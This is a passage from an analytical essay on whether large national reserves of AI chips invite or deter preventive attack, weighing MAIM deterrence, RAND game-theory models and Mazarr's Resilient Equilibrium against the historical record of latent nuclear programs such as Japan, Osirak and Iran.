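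*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that states would fight a preventive war over AI. Policymakers who have no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction and so assign V a low value. Cyberattacks might not work. Strikes on data centers would mean attacking a nuclear power, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China doing that to stop "ostensibly harmless activity". Chips serving customers look even more harmless than an AGI laboratory.

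They allow, however, that a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. This would be especially likely if the rival's best AI systems were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Leaders' dismissal of superintelligence as science fiction is also a weak safeguard, since it would last only until they saw convincing evidence to the contrary.

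Scholars dispute how much a rival has to fear. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligence that tried to neutralize it, for example by finding and destroying missile submarines. If he is right, V is well short of national ruin. Rendall and colleagues reply that leaders who wrongly feared a first strike might still be quick to attack.

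*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that belief in a decisive advantage gives states an incentive for preventive war, and that this risk can return at different stages of AI development, long after someone has built AGI. A low chance of attack in any one crisis should therefore not be too reassuring. If each of ten crises independently carried a 2% chance of an attack, the chance of at least one would be about 18%.

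The low probability also applies to war, and covert sabotage carries a much smaller expected loss for the attacker. Suppose a cyber operation would stop a dash only one time in five, but its expected loss is only 1 because the victim may never prove who did it. In quiet times, when q is 0.1, the operation's expected benefit is 2, which already exceeds that loss. The condition could therefore lead to constant low-level interference with data centers and very few open strikes.

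Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading the work on AGI over many well-protected data centers, with capacity to spare, so that an attacker could not stop it by hitting a few. Mazarr also proposes more resilience, along with mutual restraint, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Both recommendations would lower s in the long run, but neither deals with the dangerous period while the work is going on. Burdette and Demelash approach AGI as a political question and take rapid technical progress as given, which leaves open how quickly a state could convert ordinary chips, and so how much warning a rival would have before it had to choose.

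### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

Two other RAND publications use game theory to model both countries choosing at the same time. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two identical countries that each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives A. The other receives B, since it benefits from adopting AGI later. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse or loss of control. If only one accelerates, the slower country still gets AGI first with probability x, which is less than one half.

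This example assumes that A is 100, B is 20, c is 10 and x is 0.3. The table gives the expected payoff to the country whose choice is in the left-hand column.

| | Other country keeps to the baseline | Other country accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the baseline | 60 | 34 |
| Accelerates | 66 | 50 |

Accelerating is better whatever the other country does, because 66 beats 60 and 50 beats 34. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, though they could have had 60. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Abraham and colleagues show that it arises whenever:

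(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side, 16 in the example, is what a country gains by accelerating alone. If c were 20, a country that accelerated alone would get only 56, so neither would want to move first and mutual restraint would be stable. Mutual acceleration would also be stable, because a country that held back alone would get 24 instead of 40. Each country's choice would therefore depend on what it expected the other to do.

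This model doesn't include a reserve, but adding one would most likely change x, because a country that can bring in millions of extra chips has a better chance of beating one that holds back. If both countries had such reserves and x fell from 0.3 to 0.2, the gain from accelerating alone would rise to 24. Restraint would then no longer be stable if c were 20, because the gain would exceed c.

In this first version, neither country can respond to the other, so Abraham and colleagues add one in which the race runs over many rounds and AGI may arrive in any of them. Each country can hold back for as long as the other does, and accelerate permanently once it catches the other cheating. This strategy is close to the threat to match a dash. Assume for simplicity that ordinary AI earns both countries the same income however they behave. With c at 10, their formula then implies that a country gains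 from cheating only if AGI has more than a 62.5% chance of arriving in the round when the cheater is accelerating alone.

A round is in effect the time it takes to notice a cheater and respond. When AGI is unlikely to arrive within that time, the threat of punishment can keep two countries from racing, even if they would have raced in the one-round game. The threat would fail if larger reserves on both sides made AGI likely to arrive within a single round. Abraham and colleagues also stress that countries can punish only the cheating they can detect.

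The model leaves out much of what makes a reserve dangerous. The countries can hold back or accelerate, but they can't sabotage each other. They are also identical and fully informed, so the model can't represent a country with a large reserve facing a nervous rival. In the version with many rounds, accelerating changes who wins but doesn't make AGI arrive any sooner, even though that is the purpose of a dash. The model therefore helps explain why a country might be tempted to use its chips, but it doesn't cover attacks on them.

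### A game in which both sides sabotage

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds sabotage to the model. The first version is again a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, here between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in the dominant equilibrium each country sabotages the other.

"Dominant" here means that each country does better by sabotaging whether or not the other cooperates. Under MAIM, a state is supposed to hold back from a bid for superintelligence because the bid would provoke sabotage. If its rival is going to sabotage it anyway, the threat gives it no reason to hold back, though the sabotage itself might still slow its bid.

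Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable. The result for repeated play contrasts with that of Abraham and colleagues, in whose model countries can restrain each other by threatening future punishment. A long rivalry does not become stable by itself, and much depends on whether the players can reward restraint or only hurt each other.

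Cooperation becomes possible only in the last version, where the risks from misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems accumulate over time. Those risks could give both countries a reason to support nonproliferation.

Root does not add a stock of chips that either country could convert, so the model can't show whether a larger reserve would make sabotage more or less attractive. It does suggest that a country with far more chips than its rival should be wary of a world in which both sides sabotage freely, because it would have more chips to lose and its businesses also run on them.

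## Whether the reserve should be protected or left exposed

A country with a lot of chips could protect them by scattering its data centers, hardening them against missiles and hackers, and keeping spare capacity in case an attacker destroyed some. Proponents of MAIM advise against fortification because they think stability depends on each side being able to disable the other's project. Several strategists at RAND recommend protection because they think exposed data centers invite attack. Both groups care more about how easily a rival could cripple the reserve than about how large it is.

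### MAIM's case for leaving data centers exposed

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base their case on how easily a state can sabotage a rival's AI project today. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, list the weak points. The largest data centers are hard to put underground because they are so big and give off so much heat. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses soon would take time and effort that a company would rather spend on staying ahead.

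Suppose the United States and China can each cripple the other's largest project. Neither can count on finishing a dash, and neither has to panic when the other makes progress, because it can still step in later. If one fortifies its data centers, the other loses that option. In the condition D + R < B, fortification lengthens R, the time a rival needs to stop a dash. If R grows enough, a rival that waits for a dash to begin will be too late to stop it, so it must either trust the owner or attack before the fortification is finished.

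Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare fortified data centers to missile defenses. In the 1960s, when both superpowers were developing interceptors, some strategists worried that a mediocre defense would make striking first look feasible. It couldn't stop a full-scale attack, but it might stop the few missiles an enemy had left after a first strike. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited themselves to two defended sites each, with no more than 100 interceptors per site, which left most of their cities open to retaliation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to reach similar formal understandings not to fortify their AI projects.

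The ABM Treaty complicates the comparison. It let each side defend a field of missiles as well as its capital, and the only site the United States built, in North Dakota, guarded missiles. Under it, both sides could also harden their silos and hide missiles in submarines. Protecting missiles was reassuring because it made a first strike pointless, while protecting cities was alarming because it might let a country start a nuclear war and survive.

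Protecting a reserve of chips removes the main obstacle for a country that wants to dash, much as a shield over its cities would. If a country only wants to be able to match a rival's dash, protecting the chips preserves its means of response, as a silo does for missiles. An outsider looking at a newly hardened data center can't tell which kind of country built it.

In an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND considers deliberate vulnerability as one way to reassure a rival. It works only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to restrain the other side. The American AI sector has so many sites and so much redundancy that making it vulnerable enough would be hard. Private companies own most of it, which adds a political obstacle. Mueller also points out that the superpowers were vulnerable to each other far more because missile defense was physically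 difficult than because they wanted to be.

A country whose companies keep opening data centers for ordinary customers becomes harder to cripple each year, even if it never hardens any of them. To stay as exposed as MAIM requires, it might have to limit its reserve or concentrate its most advanced work at a few known sites. An understanding that covered only fortification would not address this problem.

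### The case for protecting them

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to MAIM in the month it appeared. They doubted that either country could disable hundreds of targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, or that its intelligence would be good enough to justify starting a war. They also thought the threat itself would be dangerous, and warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". If two governments each plan to attack at some unclear point in the other's progress, both will watch obsessively for that point and may well misread what they see.

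A state could also escape the threat of attack by first finishing a superintelligence, which might block the attack. That possibility would push the reserve's owner to hurry and its rival to attack early.

Another objection was that a MAIM threat might not deter anyone. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote it, the commentary argued that a state that halts its program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys. To put this in numbers, suppose a successful dash is worth 100 and would certainly succeed unless a rival sabotaged it. Let s again be the chance that sabotage works, and let K be whatever the owner loses through sabotage beyond what it would have lost by holding back. The dash pays if:

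(1 − s) × 100 > s × K

If K is zero, as the objection implies, the dash is worth attempting even when sabotage would stop it 95% of the time. If K is 25, sabotage must work more than 80% of the time to deter the dash. If K is 100, just over 50% is enough.

The objection is weaker against latent compute than against a laboratory that only pursues superintelligence. An owner that holds back keeps its chips, its cloud business and the income from both, so K could be large, but only if the saboteur wrecked data centers. Corrupting a training run would leave the chips intact, so K would be close to zero. The mildest sabotage is therefore the weakest deterrent to a dash, although it is also the least likely to start a war.

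Mazarr returned to the subject in 2026, arguing that "MAIM inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". Both superpowers experimented with weapons and plans for striking first, but Mazarr thinks their leaders always understood that a large nuclear attack would be futile, because enough of the victim's forces would survive to retaliate. In his view this understanding kept the peace, whereas MAIM relies on the belief that a first strike would succeed.

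This is right about the Cold War, but exposed data centers are less dangerous than exposed missiles in one respect. Sabotaging a country's data centers, unlike destroying its missiles, leaves it able to hit back. It would still have its missiles, submarines and most of its spies and hackers, and it could cripple the attacker's data centers in return. Striking first therefore doesn't bring the usual advantage. The pressure to hurry comes from the fear that the other side's AI will soon make sabotage impossible. If Mazarr is right that superintelligence will arrive gradually, that pressure should be milder than "hair-trigger" suggests.

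Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally pledge not to preempt each other's AI progress, and each would avoid using new AI capabilities to subjugate others. They would gather much better intelligence on each other's programs, and the United States would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience. This includes concealing, dispersing, defending and hardening AI infrastructure, and building in redundancy, so that no one could expect to disable it in one attack. It also includes preparing society for threats that Mazarr considers likelier than a sudden bid for hegemony, such as terrorists with AI-designed pathogens.

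He accepts that the pledge would do little by itself, because the two governments trust each other too little. Protection would make it more believable. A government that promises not to attack an exposed project gives up a valuable option, and it might break the promise if it became frightened. It gives up little if an attack would probably fail. In Root's one-shot game, where each country does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, a pledge alone would fail at once.

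In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a similar strategy for the United States. In nuclear planning, a country that rides out an attack absorbs it before responding, which it can do only if enough of its forces survive. Frelinger and Mueller also draw on the developments that stabilized the Cold War rivalry. They want to make the AI sector more resilient and develop counters to an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy is meant to prevent a disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep American leaders' options open afterward. It is not intended to win the race or slow it.

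Good countermeasures to a rival's weapons would give Washington less reason to attack that rival, which protected data centers can't do. In the earlier condition for an attack, s × q × V > C, these countermeasures lower V, the harm the United States would suffer if the rival's dash succeeded. A resilient AI sector instead lowers s for anyone considering an attack on the United States. Fearon's essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues gives examples of countermeasures for nuclear forces, such as decoys, random movements and control systems cut off from outside networks.

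Mueller acknowledges that a government must pay for most defenses in advance, whether or not anyone attacks, and that guarding some weak points may achieve little if the attacker can choose others. Companies may also refuse to accept the loss of efficiency, and defenses that only make an attack unlikely to succeed won't deter an attacker who loses almost nothing by trying. For larger attacks, Mueller would rely partly on the threat of retaliation, and mentions that a country can make this threat more credible by placing likely targets near civilians. MAIM's proponents instead want data centers far from cities, so that an attack can stay limited.

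### Hendrycks and Khoja's reply

Wildeford and Delaney had also criticized the analogy with nuclear deterrence. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* makes the objection under the heading "MAIM doesn't work like MAD". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM was never supposed to work like MAD, because it relies on preemption rather than retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They argue that a state sabotages a project because it sees the project as an imminent threat, so it doesn't need a secure retaliatory force. The saboteur also doesn't need to be identified, because the prospect of sabotage by anyone may deter a state.

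MAIM's defenders in effect accept Mazarr's description of it but deny that it is a criticism. Accepting that description weakens the comparison with the ABM Treaty, which was valuable because it preserved each side's ability to retaliate. Iran is also an awkward example for a theory about great powers, since it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Hendrycks and Khoja have a better answer to the warning about a hair trigger. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments in any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone had adopted MAIM as a doctrine. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI projects, and cyber commands already prepare attacks on them, as part of their normal work. MAIM would at least add agreed escalation ladders, talks about what each side would not tolerate, and inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the charge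 that threatening sabotage is coercive. They think a bid for total dominance is coercive, and that sabotaging it is self-defense.

This shows that a world without MAIM would also be dangerous, but not that MAIM is safer than Mazarr's alternative. Talks and inspections don't depend on a threat to attack, although Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary governments would accept them without one. Their claim that escalation is unavoidable assumes that states take no cooperative measures, and Mazarr proposes several. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), credits the original proposal with raising the right problem but finds that, in its current form, it fails the conditions for stable deterrence.

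Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can help even if a determined state keeps going, because sabotage and the burden of guarding against it would slow the project down. Rivals could also tie their threats to the most dangerous methods, above all a fully automated cycle in which AI systems design their successors, so that a state might choose a less risky route. If a state instead hardened its projects while refusing to negotiate or allow inspections, it would reveal its "belligerent intentions", and others could justifiably consider stronger action.

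Hardening is stronger evidence of a planned dash when fewer peaceful countries would do it too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a country is planning a dash, and that it would certainly harden its data centers if it were. If half of peaceful countries would also harden theirs, for example to keep out thieves and terrorists, then seeing the work raises the chance of a planned dash to only about 18%. If just 5% of peaceful countries would, the chance rises to about 69%. Without an agreement not to fortify, a rival that treated hardening as proof of a dash would usually be wrong. An agreement could make hardening a much clearer warning by giving peaceful countries a reason not to do it.

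### What protection does to a dash

Protecting a reserve gives the rival less reason to strike early, but it also takes away the rival's means of stopping a dash. In the earlier crisis example, the rival sees a 30% chance of losing 100 to a successful dash. Attacking loses it 10 and works half the time. If the rival attacks, its expected loss is therefore 25, with 15 from the chance that the dash succeeds anyway and 10 from the attack itself.

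Now suppose the owner has protected its chips so well that an attack would work only 10% of the time. Attacking would prevent an expected loss of only 3, so the rival holds back, but its expected loss has risen to 30.

The effect of protection depends on why the owner might dash. If the owner mainly fears losing its chips, protection should make it less likely to dash. If the chance of a successful dash then falls to 15%, the rival expects to lose 15, down from 25 when it could attack. An ambitious owner might instead take advantage of its safety. If the chance rises to 50%, the rival expects to lose 50. In this example, the rival gains from the owner's protection only if protection brings the chance of a successful dash below 25%.

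A rival that can't stop a dash may still be able to catch up if its own chips survive. The following table assumes that country A dashes and that country B has enough chips to follow.

| Whose chips would survive an attack | Can B stop A's dash? | Could B still catch up if A finished first? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country's | Yes | Only if A leaves B's chips alone |
| Only A's | No | Only if A leaves B's chips alone |
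| Only B's | Yes | Yes, if A's lead is not decisive |
| Both countries' | No | Yes, if A's lead is not decisive |

MAIM would keep the two countries in the top row. Resilient Equilibrium would move them to the bottom row, where B can no longer stop A but A can't easily make its lead permanent by destroying B's data centers. Protecting B's chips lengthens M, the time A needs as the sole owner of a decisive capability. The dangerous row is the one where only A's chips would survive. B can then neither stop the dash nor count on recovering from it, so it has a strong reason to act before A finishes its defenses. If both countries want to protect their reserves, they would do better to work at a similar pace.

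The bottom row also has weaknesses. Chips that would survive today's missiles and hackers might not survive whatever a superintelligence invents, and M would then be short. Frelinger and Mueller's countermeasures are meant to address this. Mazarr, who expects gradual progress, allows that a single, profound threshold could change everything. His proposal is therefore strongest if a rival has time to adapt, and weakest in the scenario MAIM is designed for.

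Protecting B's data centers also does little to help B if A builds a superintelligence and loses control of it, and under Resilient Equilibrium B would have promised not to interfere. Mazarr's plan includes work on aligning and controlling AI, but no means of stopping a reckless government. People who think loss of control is the main danger therefore have more reason to want data centers left exposed, regardless of how that affects relations between the great powers.

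A state could also protect its reserve against some attacks and not others. Mueller observes that an attack small enough to conceal will usually have limited effects, while no one could bomb American data centers anonymously. Suppose owners blocked the cheap and deniable methods, and any remaining sabotage with a 50% chance of success would cost the attacker 40. With V at 100, sabotage would be worthwhile only if the rival thought a successful dash more than 80% likely. The rival would have no reason to interfere routinely, but it could still act against a dash that was plainly under way. Rehman and colleagues would doubt that any such attack was possible without nuclear weapons. Even so, guarding against theft and hacking first, and building concrete bunkers later or never, seems less provocative than doing everything at once.

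### Mazarr's two proposals

Mazarr's position seems inconsistent with his support in the 1990s for virtual nuclear arsenals, whose disassembled parts critics saw as tempting targets. MAIM would preserve a similar arrangement, in which each side could destroy the other's capability before it was ready, and Mazarr now considers that dangerous.

The two proposals share an aim, however. In the description Ford quotes, virtual arsenals would take nuclear weapons out of daily operation and push them "to the margins of world politics". Resilient Equilibrium would marginalize preventive attack in a similar way. Under both, a country deters mainly through what it could still do after its opponent had moved, so it needs a capability that survives. Survivability was the weak point of virtual arsenals, and Mazarr has made it the centerpiece of his AI proposal, so the later view improves on the earlier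 one in that respect.

The comparison between virtual arsenals and Resilient Equilibrium is weaker on restraint. Virtual arsenals would have required every nuclear power to give up its ready weapons. Resilient Equilibrium proposes that governments give up preemption but keep building AI fast enough to keep pace. It includes no equivalent of taking warheads off missiles, such as a limit on how quickly a state could move chips from customers to a single project.

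Ford distinguishes a virtual arsenal that a country maintains deliberately from one that it has only because it owns civilian nuclear technology, and he suggests that the two might behave differently in a crisis. Mazarr proposed a deliberate virtual nuclear arsenal with a known reassembly time. Today's chip reserves are mostly a by-product of commerce, and no treaty limits how ready they can be for a dash. Resilient Equilibrium would make them harder to destroy but no slower to convert, while a closer counterpart to virtual arsenals would make them both harder to destroy and slower to convert.

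## What the record of nuclear latency shows

Since the 1940s, more than thirty countries have had plants that could make the material for a nuclear bomb. Most of these countries never built a weapon, and many of the plants had a commercial use, as data centers do today. The history of these countries is the closest thing to evidence on whether a latent capability protects its owner or draws an attack.

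### Counting the latent states

To build a bomb, a country has to obtain fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium), turn it into a weapon, and fit the weapon to a missile or other delivery system. Obtaining the material is by far the hardest part, so researchers usually call a country latent once it has a plant that can enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach published their Nuclear Latency dataset in 2015. They began with the 69 countries that had built a research reactor and searched trade journals and other open sources for every enrichment or reprocessing plant from 1939 to 2012. They counted a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed that it existed.

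They found 241 plants in 31 countries, and only ten of those countries went on to build nuclear weapons. Twenty-two of the 31 built plants partly or wholly for military purposes, so at least a dozen took some step toward a bomb without building one.

Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* (2024) extended the list to about 250 sites in 33 countries. Sverre Lodgaard, who reviewed the book, reports that thirteen of the countries could make only gram quantities of fissile material in a laboratory, ten could make enough for at least one bomb, and ten acquired nuclear weapons. The 2015 analysis treats a country with one small laboratory plant the same as one with an industrial complex, so it can't show whether a larger capability deters better than a small one, which is what an owner of AI chips would most like to know.

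### Whether latency deters attacks

Fuhrmann and Tkach looked at pairs of countries in each year from 1945 to 2000 to see whether one had started a militarized dispute with the other. These disputes include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. A country with a working enrichment or reprocessing plant but no nuclear weapons was nearly 40% less likely to be the target. The result held when they accounted for whether the country was actively trying to build a bomb.

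Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of starting a dispute in any given year. A 40% reduction would lower that to 3%. Over ten years, the chance of at least one dispute would fall from about 40% to about 26%.

Two years later, *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (Mehta and Whitlark, 2017) concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". The study used a different research design and counted only violent disputes. Latent states were no less likely than other states to be targeted in these disputes, and they were more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes themselves. Later researchers also found no protective effect after controlling for how hawkish each country's leader was.

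For a compute reserve, the results on violence matter more than those on threats and shows of force, and they are not reassuring for its owner. But neither set is strong evidence of causation. Fuhrmann and Tkach described their result as a correlation, and many latent states were American allies, which are dangerous to attack whether or not they have an enrichment plant because the United States has promised to defend them.

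The studies may also disagree because they average together countries that frightened their neighbors and those that did not. In his book, Fuhrmann separates restrained programs, in which countries keep the option of a bomb open, from those in which countries are racing to build one. He used United Nations votes to measure how similar the foreign policies of pairs of rivals were between 1946 and 2010. He compared the change in similarity after one rival gained an enrichment or reprocessing plant with the change in similar pairs where neither had.

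The rivals' policies became 8 to 12% more similar when the new plant belonged to a restrained program, and this lasted at least six years. They became 10 to 32% less similar when the plant belonged to a racing program. Fuhrmann also finds that restrained latent states had fewer international crises. States that raced got less reliable deterrence and faced a significant risk of preventive attack.

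Votes at the United Nations are very different from decisions about war. Measuring restraint is also a problem, as Fuhrmann acknowledges. He recorded what each government was doing, but its rivals reacted to what they thought it was doing. Even officials of the same country can disagree about what a rival is doing, as some Israelis did with Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu over Iran.

Fuhrmann found that restrained latent states were able to discourage their rivals from building nuclear weapons, which bears directly on whether a reserve could deter a dash. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the first chapter of his book, explains that these states do so by threatening to build a bomb in response. A threat to attack a country merely for arming itself would not be believable. The threat to build a bomb doesn't work when the rival is more worried about another danger. Before its first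 nuclear test in 2006, North Korea was more concerned about American nuclear weapons than about what South Korea might build.

The stakes must also be high enough for the owner to accept the consequences of carrying out the threat. When Russian military planes briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, no one would have expected Japan to build a nuclear bomb in response. An owner of chips would have the same difficulty deterring minor sabotage. It might plausibly answer a rival's dash for superintelligence with its own, but it is unlikely to take that gamble over a single corrupted training run.

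### How close is too close

The political scientist Tristan Volpe studies how countries use the possibility of building a bomb to win concessions, mainly from the United States. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) finds a "sweet spot" between too little latency and too much. Washington can ignore the threat if a country is far from a bomb, but may assume that a country very close to one will build it whatever concessions it receives. Volpe developed the argument in his 2023 book, *Leveraging Latency*.

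A simple calculation shows why leverage can rise and then fall. Suppose another nuclear-armed country would harm Washington's interests by 100 units, a number invented for illustration. The largest concession Washington should offer is worth 100 times the amount by which it lowers the chance that the country arms.

| Latency | Chance of arming if Washington refuses | Chance of arming if Washington concedes | Most Washington should offer |
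|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| Medium | 60% | 10% | 50 |
| High | 95% | 80% | 15 |

The country in the bottom row is the most capable of building a bomb, but its promise not to build one is worth little. A rival considering a dash for superintelligence would similarly compare the chance that the reserve's owner will dash if the rival does with the chance that it will dash even if the rival doesn't. Adding chips to the reserve raises the first chance, which helps deterrence, but if it raises the second just as much, the rival has no more reason to hold back than before.

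Fuhrmann thinks that even a country with fissile material can reassure others by joining and obeying the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and by avoiding work with no civilian purpose, such as designing explosives or preparing a test site. Volpe accepts that agreements can signal restraint but argues that once a country can make the material, it would have to give up too much to send a convincing signal.

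### Why governments attack nuclear programs

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2009), the first large statistical study of attacks on nuclear programs, covers cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a government struck, or seriously considered striking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. Governments were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they believed the country might use a bomb or behave aggressively in other ways. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not appear to deter them.

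In the version published in 2010, Fuhrmann and Kreps estimate a coefficient of 2.845 for violent conflict between the two countries. That is nearly three times its standard error of 1.006, so the association is unlikely to be due to chance. In 2020, other researchers reproduced the estimate from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but adds no cases to a very short list.

The finding about retaliation is surprising, because the fear of a wider war clearly influenced some individual decisions. Fuhrmann says in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the United States held back from bombing North Korea in 1994 partly because it expected the military toll to be too high. Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. Indian officials worried about international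 condemnation, among other things.

These accounts are compatible if a sense of threat mostly determines which programs a government considers attacking, while the downsides and the odds of success help determine whether it goes ahead. Governments have considered such attacks far more often than they have carried them out. When Fuhrmann wrote, they had bombed nuclear facilities only a handful of times outside ongoing wars. But such attacks may be getting more common. In *Turning a Blind Eye*, Horschig finds an overall increase in preventive attacks on nuclear programs between 1942 and 2023.

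### Japan, China, Iraq and Iran

Japan has a large nuclear industry, including commercial plants that can produce fissile material, and no one has attacked it. Japanese officials have sometimes mentioned the military value of this capacity. Two former defense ministers described it as a deterrent, and an unnamed defense official said that if a North Korean missile hit Japanese soil, work on a bomb would probably begin. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, still considers Japan, Germany and the Netherlands especially well placed to benefit from latency, because few if any foreign observers suspect them of having a crash program.

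All three are also allies of the United States. Fuhrmann considers the American alliance system a major reason Japan has not built nuclear weapons, and the alliance would make an attack on Japan dangerous even if Japan had no nuclear plants. Japan therefore shows that rivals can tolerate a large latent capability for decades, but it is a poor test of whether that capability deters them.

The United States threatened China with nuclear weapons during the Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s, and Mao Zedong responded to the first crisis by pushing hard for a Chinese bomb. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy seriously considered using force to stop the program. Officials discussed using tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants.

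China met most of the conditions that Fuhrmann associates with attack. It was an authoritarian country racing for a bomb, and it had recently fought the United States in Korea. But American officials thought the military consequences of an attack would be too severe, and China tested its first weapon in October 1964. The United States has lived with a Chinese nuclear arsenal for more than sixty years. Kennedy could not have known that it would, and a president worried about Chinese superintelligence would be equally unsure whether the United States could live with that.

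Iraq bought its Osirak reactor from France for peaceful purposes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected it under safeguards. Iran bombed the reactor in 1980, early in the Iran-Iraq War, but did little damage. Israel destroyed it the following year, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed that waiting would allow Saddam Hussein to build several bombs. The program also depended on this one reactor, so a single successful raid could set it back. Osirak's civilian purpose and regular inspections did not prevent the attacks, which suggests that serving ordinary customers may not protect data centers either.

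The Israeli raid did not end Iraq's interest in the bomb. Fuhrmann says Iraq tried very hard to build one between 1981 and 1991, until the Gulf War and the intrusive inspections that followed stopped it. Scholars still debate how much the raid achieved, but it at least shows that a government may be free to start again after losing its most important facility, with more reason to hide its work.

Iran had a weapons program in the late 1980s and 1990s, though experts disagree about what it intended after 2003. Former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani predicted that once Iran had mastered nuclear fuel production, attacking it would be "foolhardy". Iran spread its program over at least five known sites and built the Fordow enrichment plant about 300 feet under a mountain. Fuhrmann expects dispersal and hardening to discourage an attack, because the attacker has more to destroy and less chance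 of destroying it all.

Israel nevertheless began striking Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and military commanders on June 13, 2025, and the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on June 22. A ceasefire followed two days later. In July, Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors lost track of roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. The United Nations restored its sanctions on Iran in September.

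Rafsanjani's prediction was wrong, and so was the hope that burying and scattering a program would be enough. The aftermath may matter more for AI, because the attackers damaged the facilities they knew about but then knew less about what was left. A rival that sabotages a compute reserve could similarly lose whatever inspections or informal contacts had allowed it to notice a dash early.

| | How rivals saw the program | Violence between the two sides | Key sites | Outcome |
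|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Restrained | None in recent decades | Many | Rivals left it alone |
| China, 1963–64 | Racing for a bomb | Korean War | Several | The United States considered an attack and held back |
| Iraq, 1981 | Racing for a bomb | Wars of 1948 and 1973 | One | Israel attacked |
| Iran, 2025 | Disputed | Direct exchanges of fire with Israel in 2024 | At least five, some underground | Israel and the United States attacked |

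The clearest difference between Japan and the other three is a history of violence. Algeria's case supports the same conclusion. Algeria may have wanted a bomb and was among the governments least willing to consider normal relations with Israel, but the two had never fought a major war, and Israel did not attack its reactors. A belief that a country is racing to build a bomb adds to the danger, although Iran's case shows that a government may attack even when experts disagree about whether the country is racing.

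American leaders saw a serious threat from China, but they did not attack, mainly because the losses from fighting it (C in the earlier condition for an attack) would have been too high. The number of sites seems to matter less against a very strong attacker. Iran had more and deeper sites than Iraq, but this only meant that Israel needed American help to reach them all.

Iran's case also gives some support to Volpe's argument, since its closeness to a bomb made its assurances hard to believe. Japan's case supports Fuhrmann's argument, since Japan is also close to a bomb and its assurances have held up. How rivals interpret a large capability appears to depend heavily on their past relations with the country that has it, and the United States and China don't trust each other the way Japan's allies trust Japan.

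### From enrichment plants to data centers

Fuhrmann's results suggest that a large reserve is safest when its owner can show restraint. Restraint is easier to show with nuclear technology because everyone knows what the finished product is. A country can enrich uranium for reactors and visibly refrain from designing warheads. No one knows which step comes last on the way to superintelligence, so a government can't reassure its rivals by stopping just short of it. Some of the American companies that own the chips also say they are trying to build superintelligence. A rival could easily mistake the United States for what Fuhrmann calls a racing state, even if the U.S. government had never decided to race.

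Inspectors can also weigh fissile material. Under one arrangement, governments declare their stocks of civilian plutonium and highly enriched uranium to the IAEA every year. Even these declarations are incomplete. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, China stopped reporting in 2016, and the United Kingdom and the United States had not submitted their figures for 2023 as of March 2025. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that 21 of their 31 countries had built at least one plant in secret. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, and counting chips would not reveal what they were computing.

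Bombing a working reactor could spread radiation, as the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima did, so governments that attack nuclear facilities tend to do it before the facilities start operating. Bombing a data center carries no such risk, so an attacker has no comparable reason to strike before it opens or to spare it afterward.

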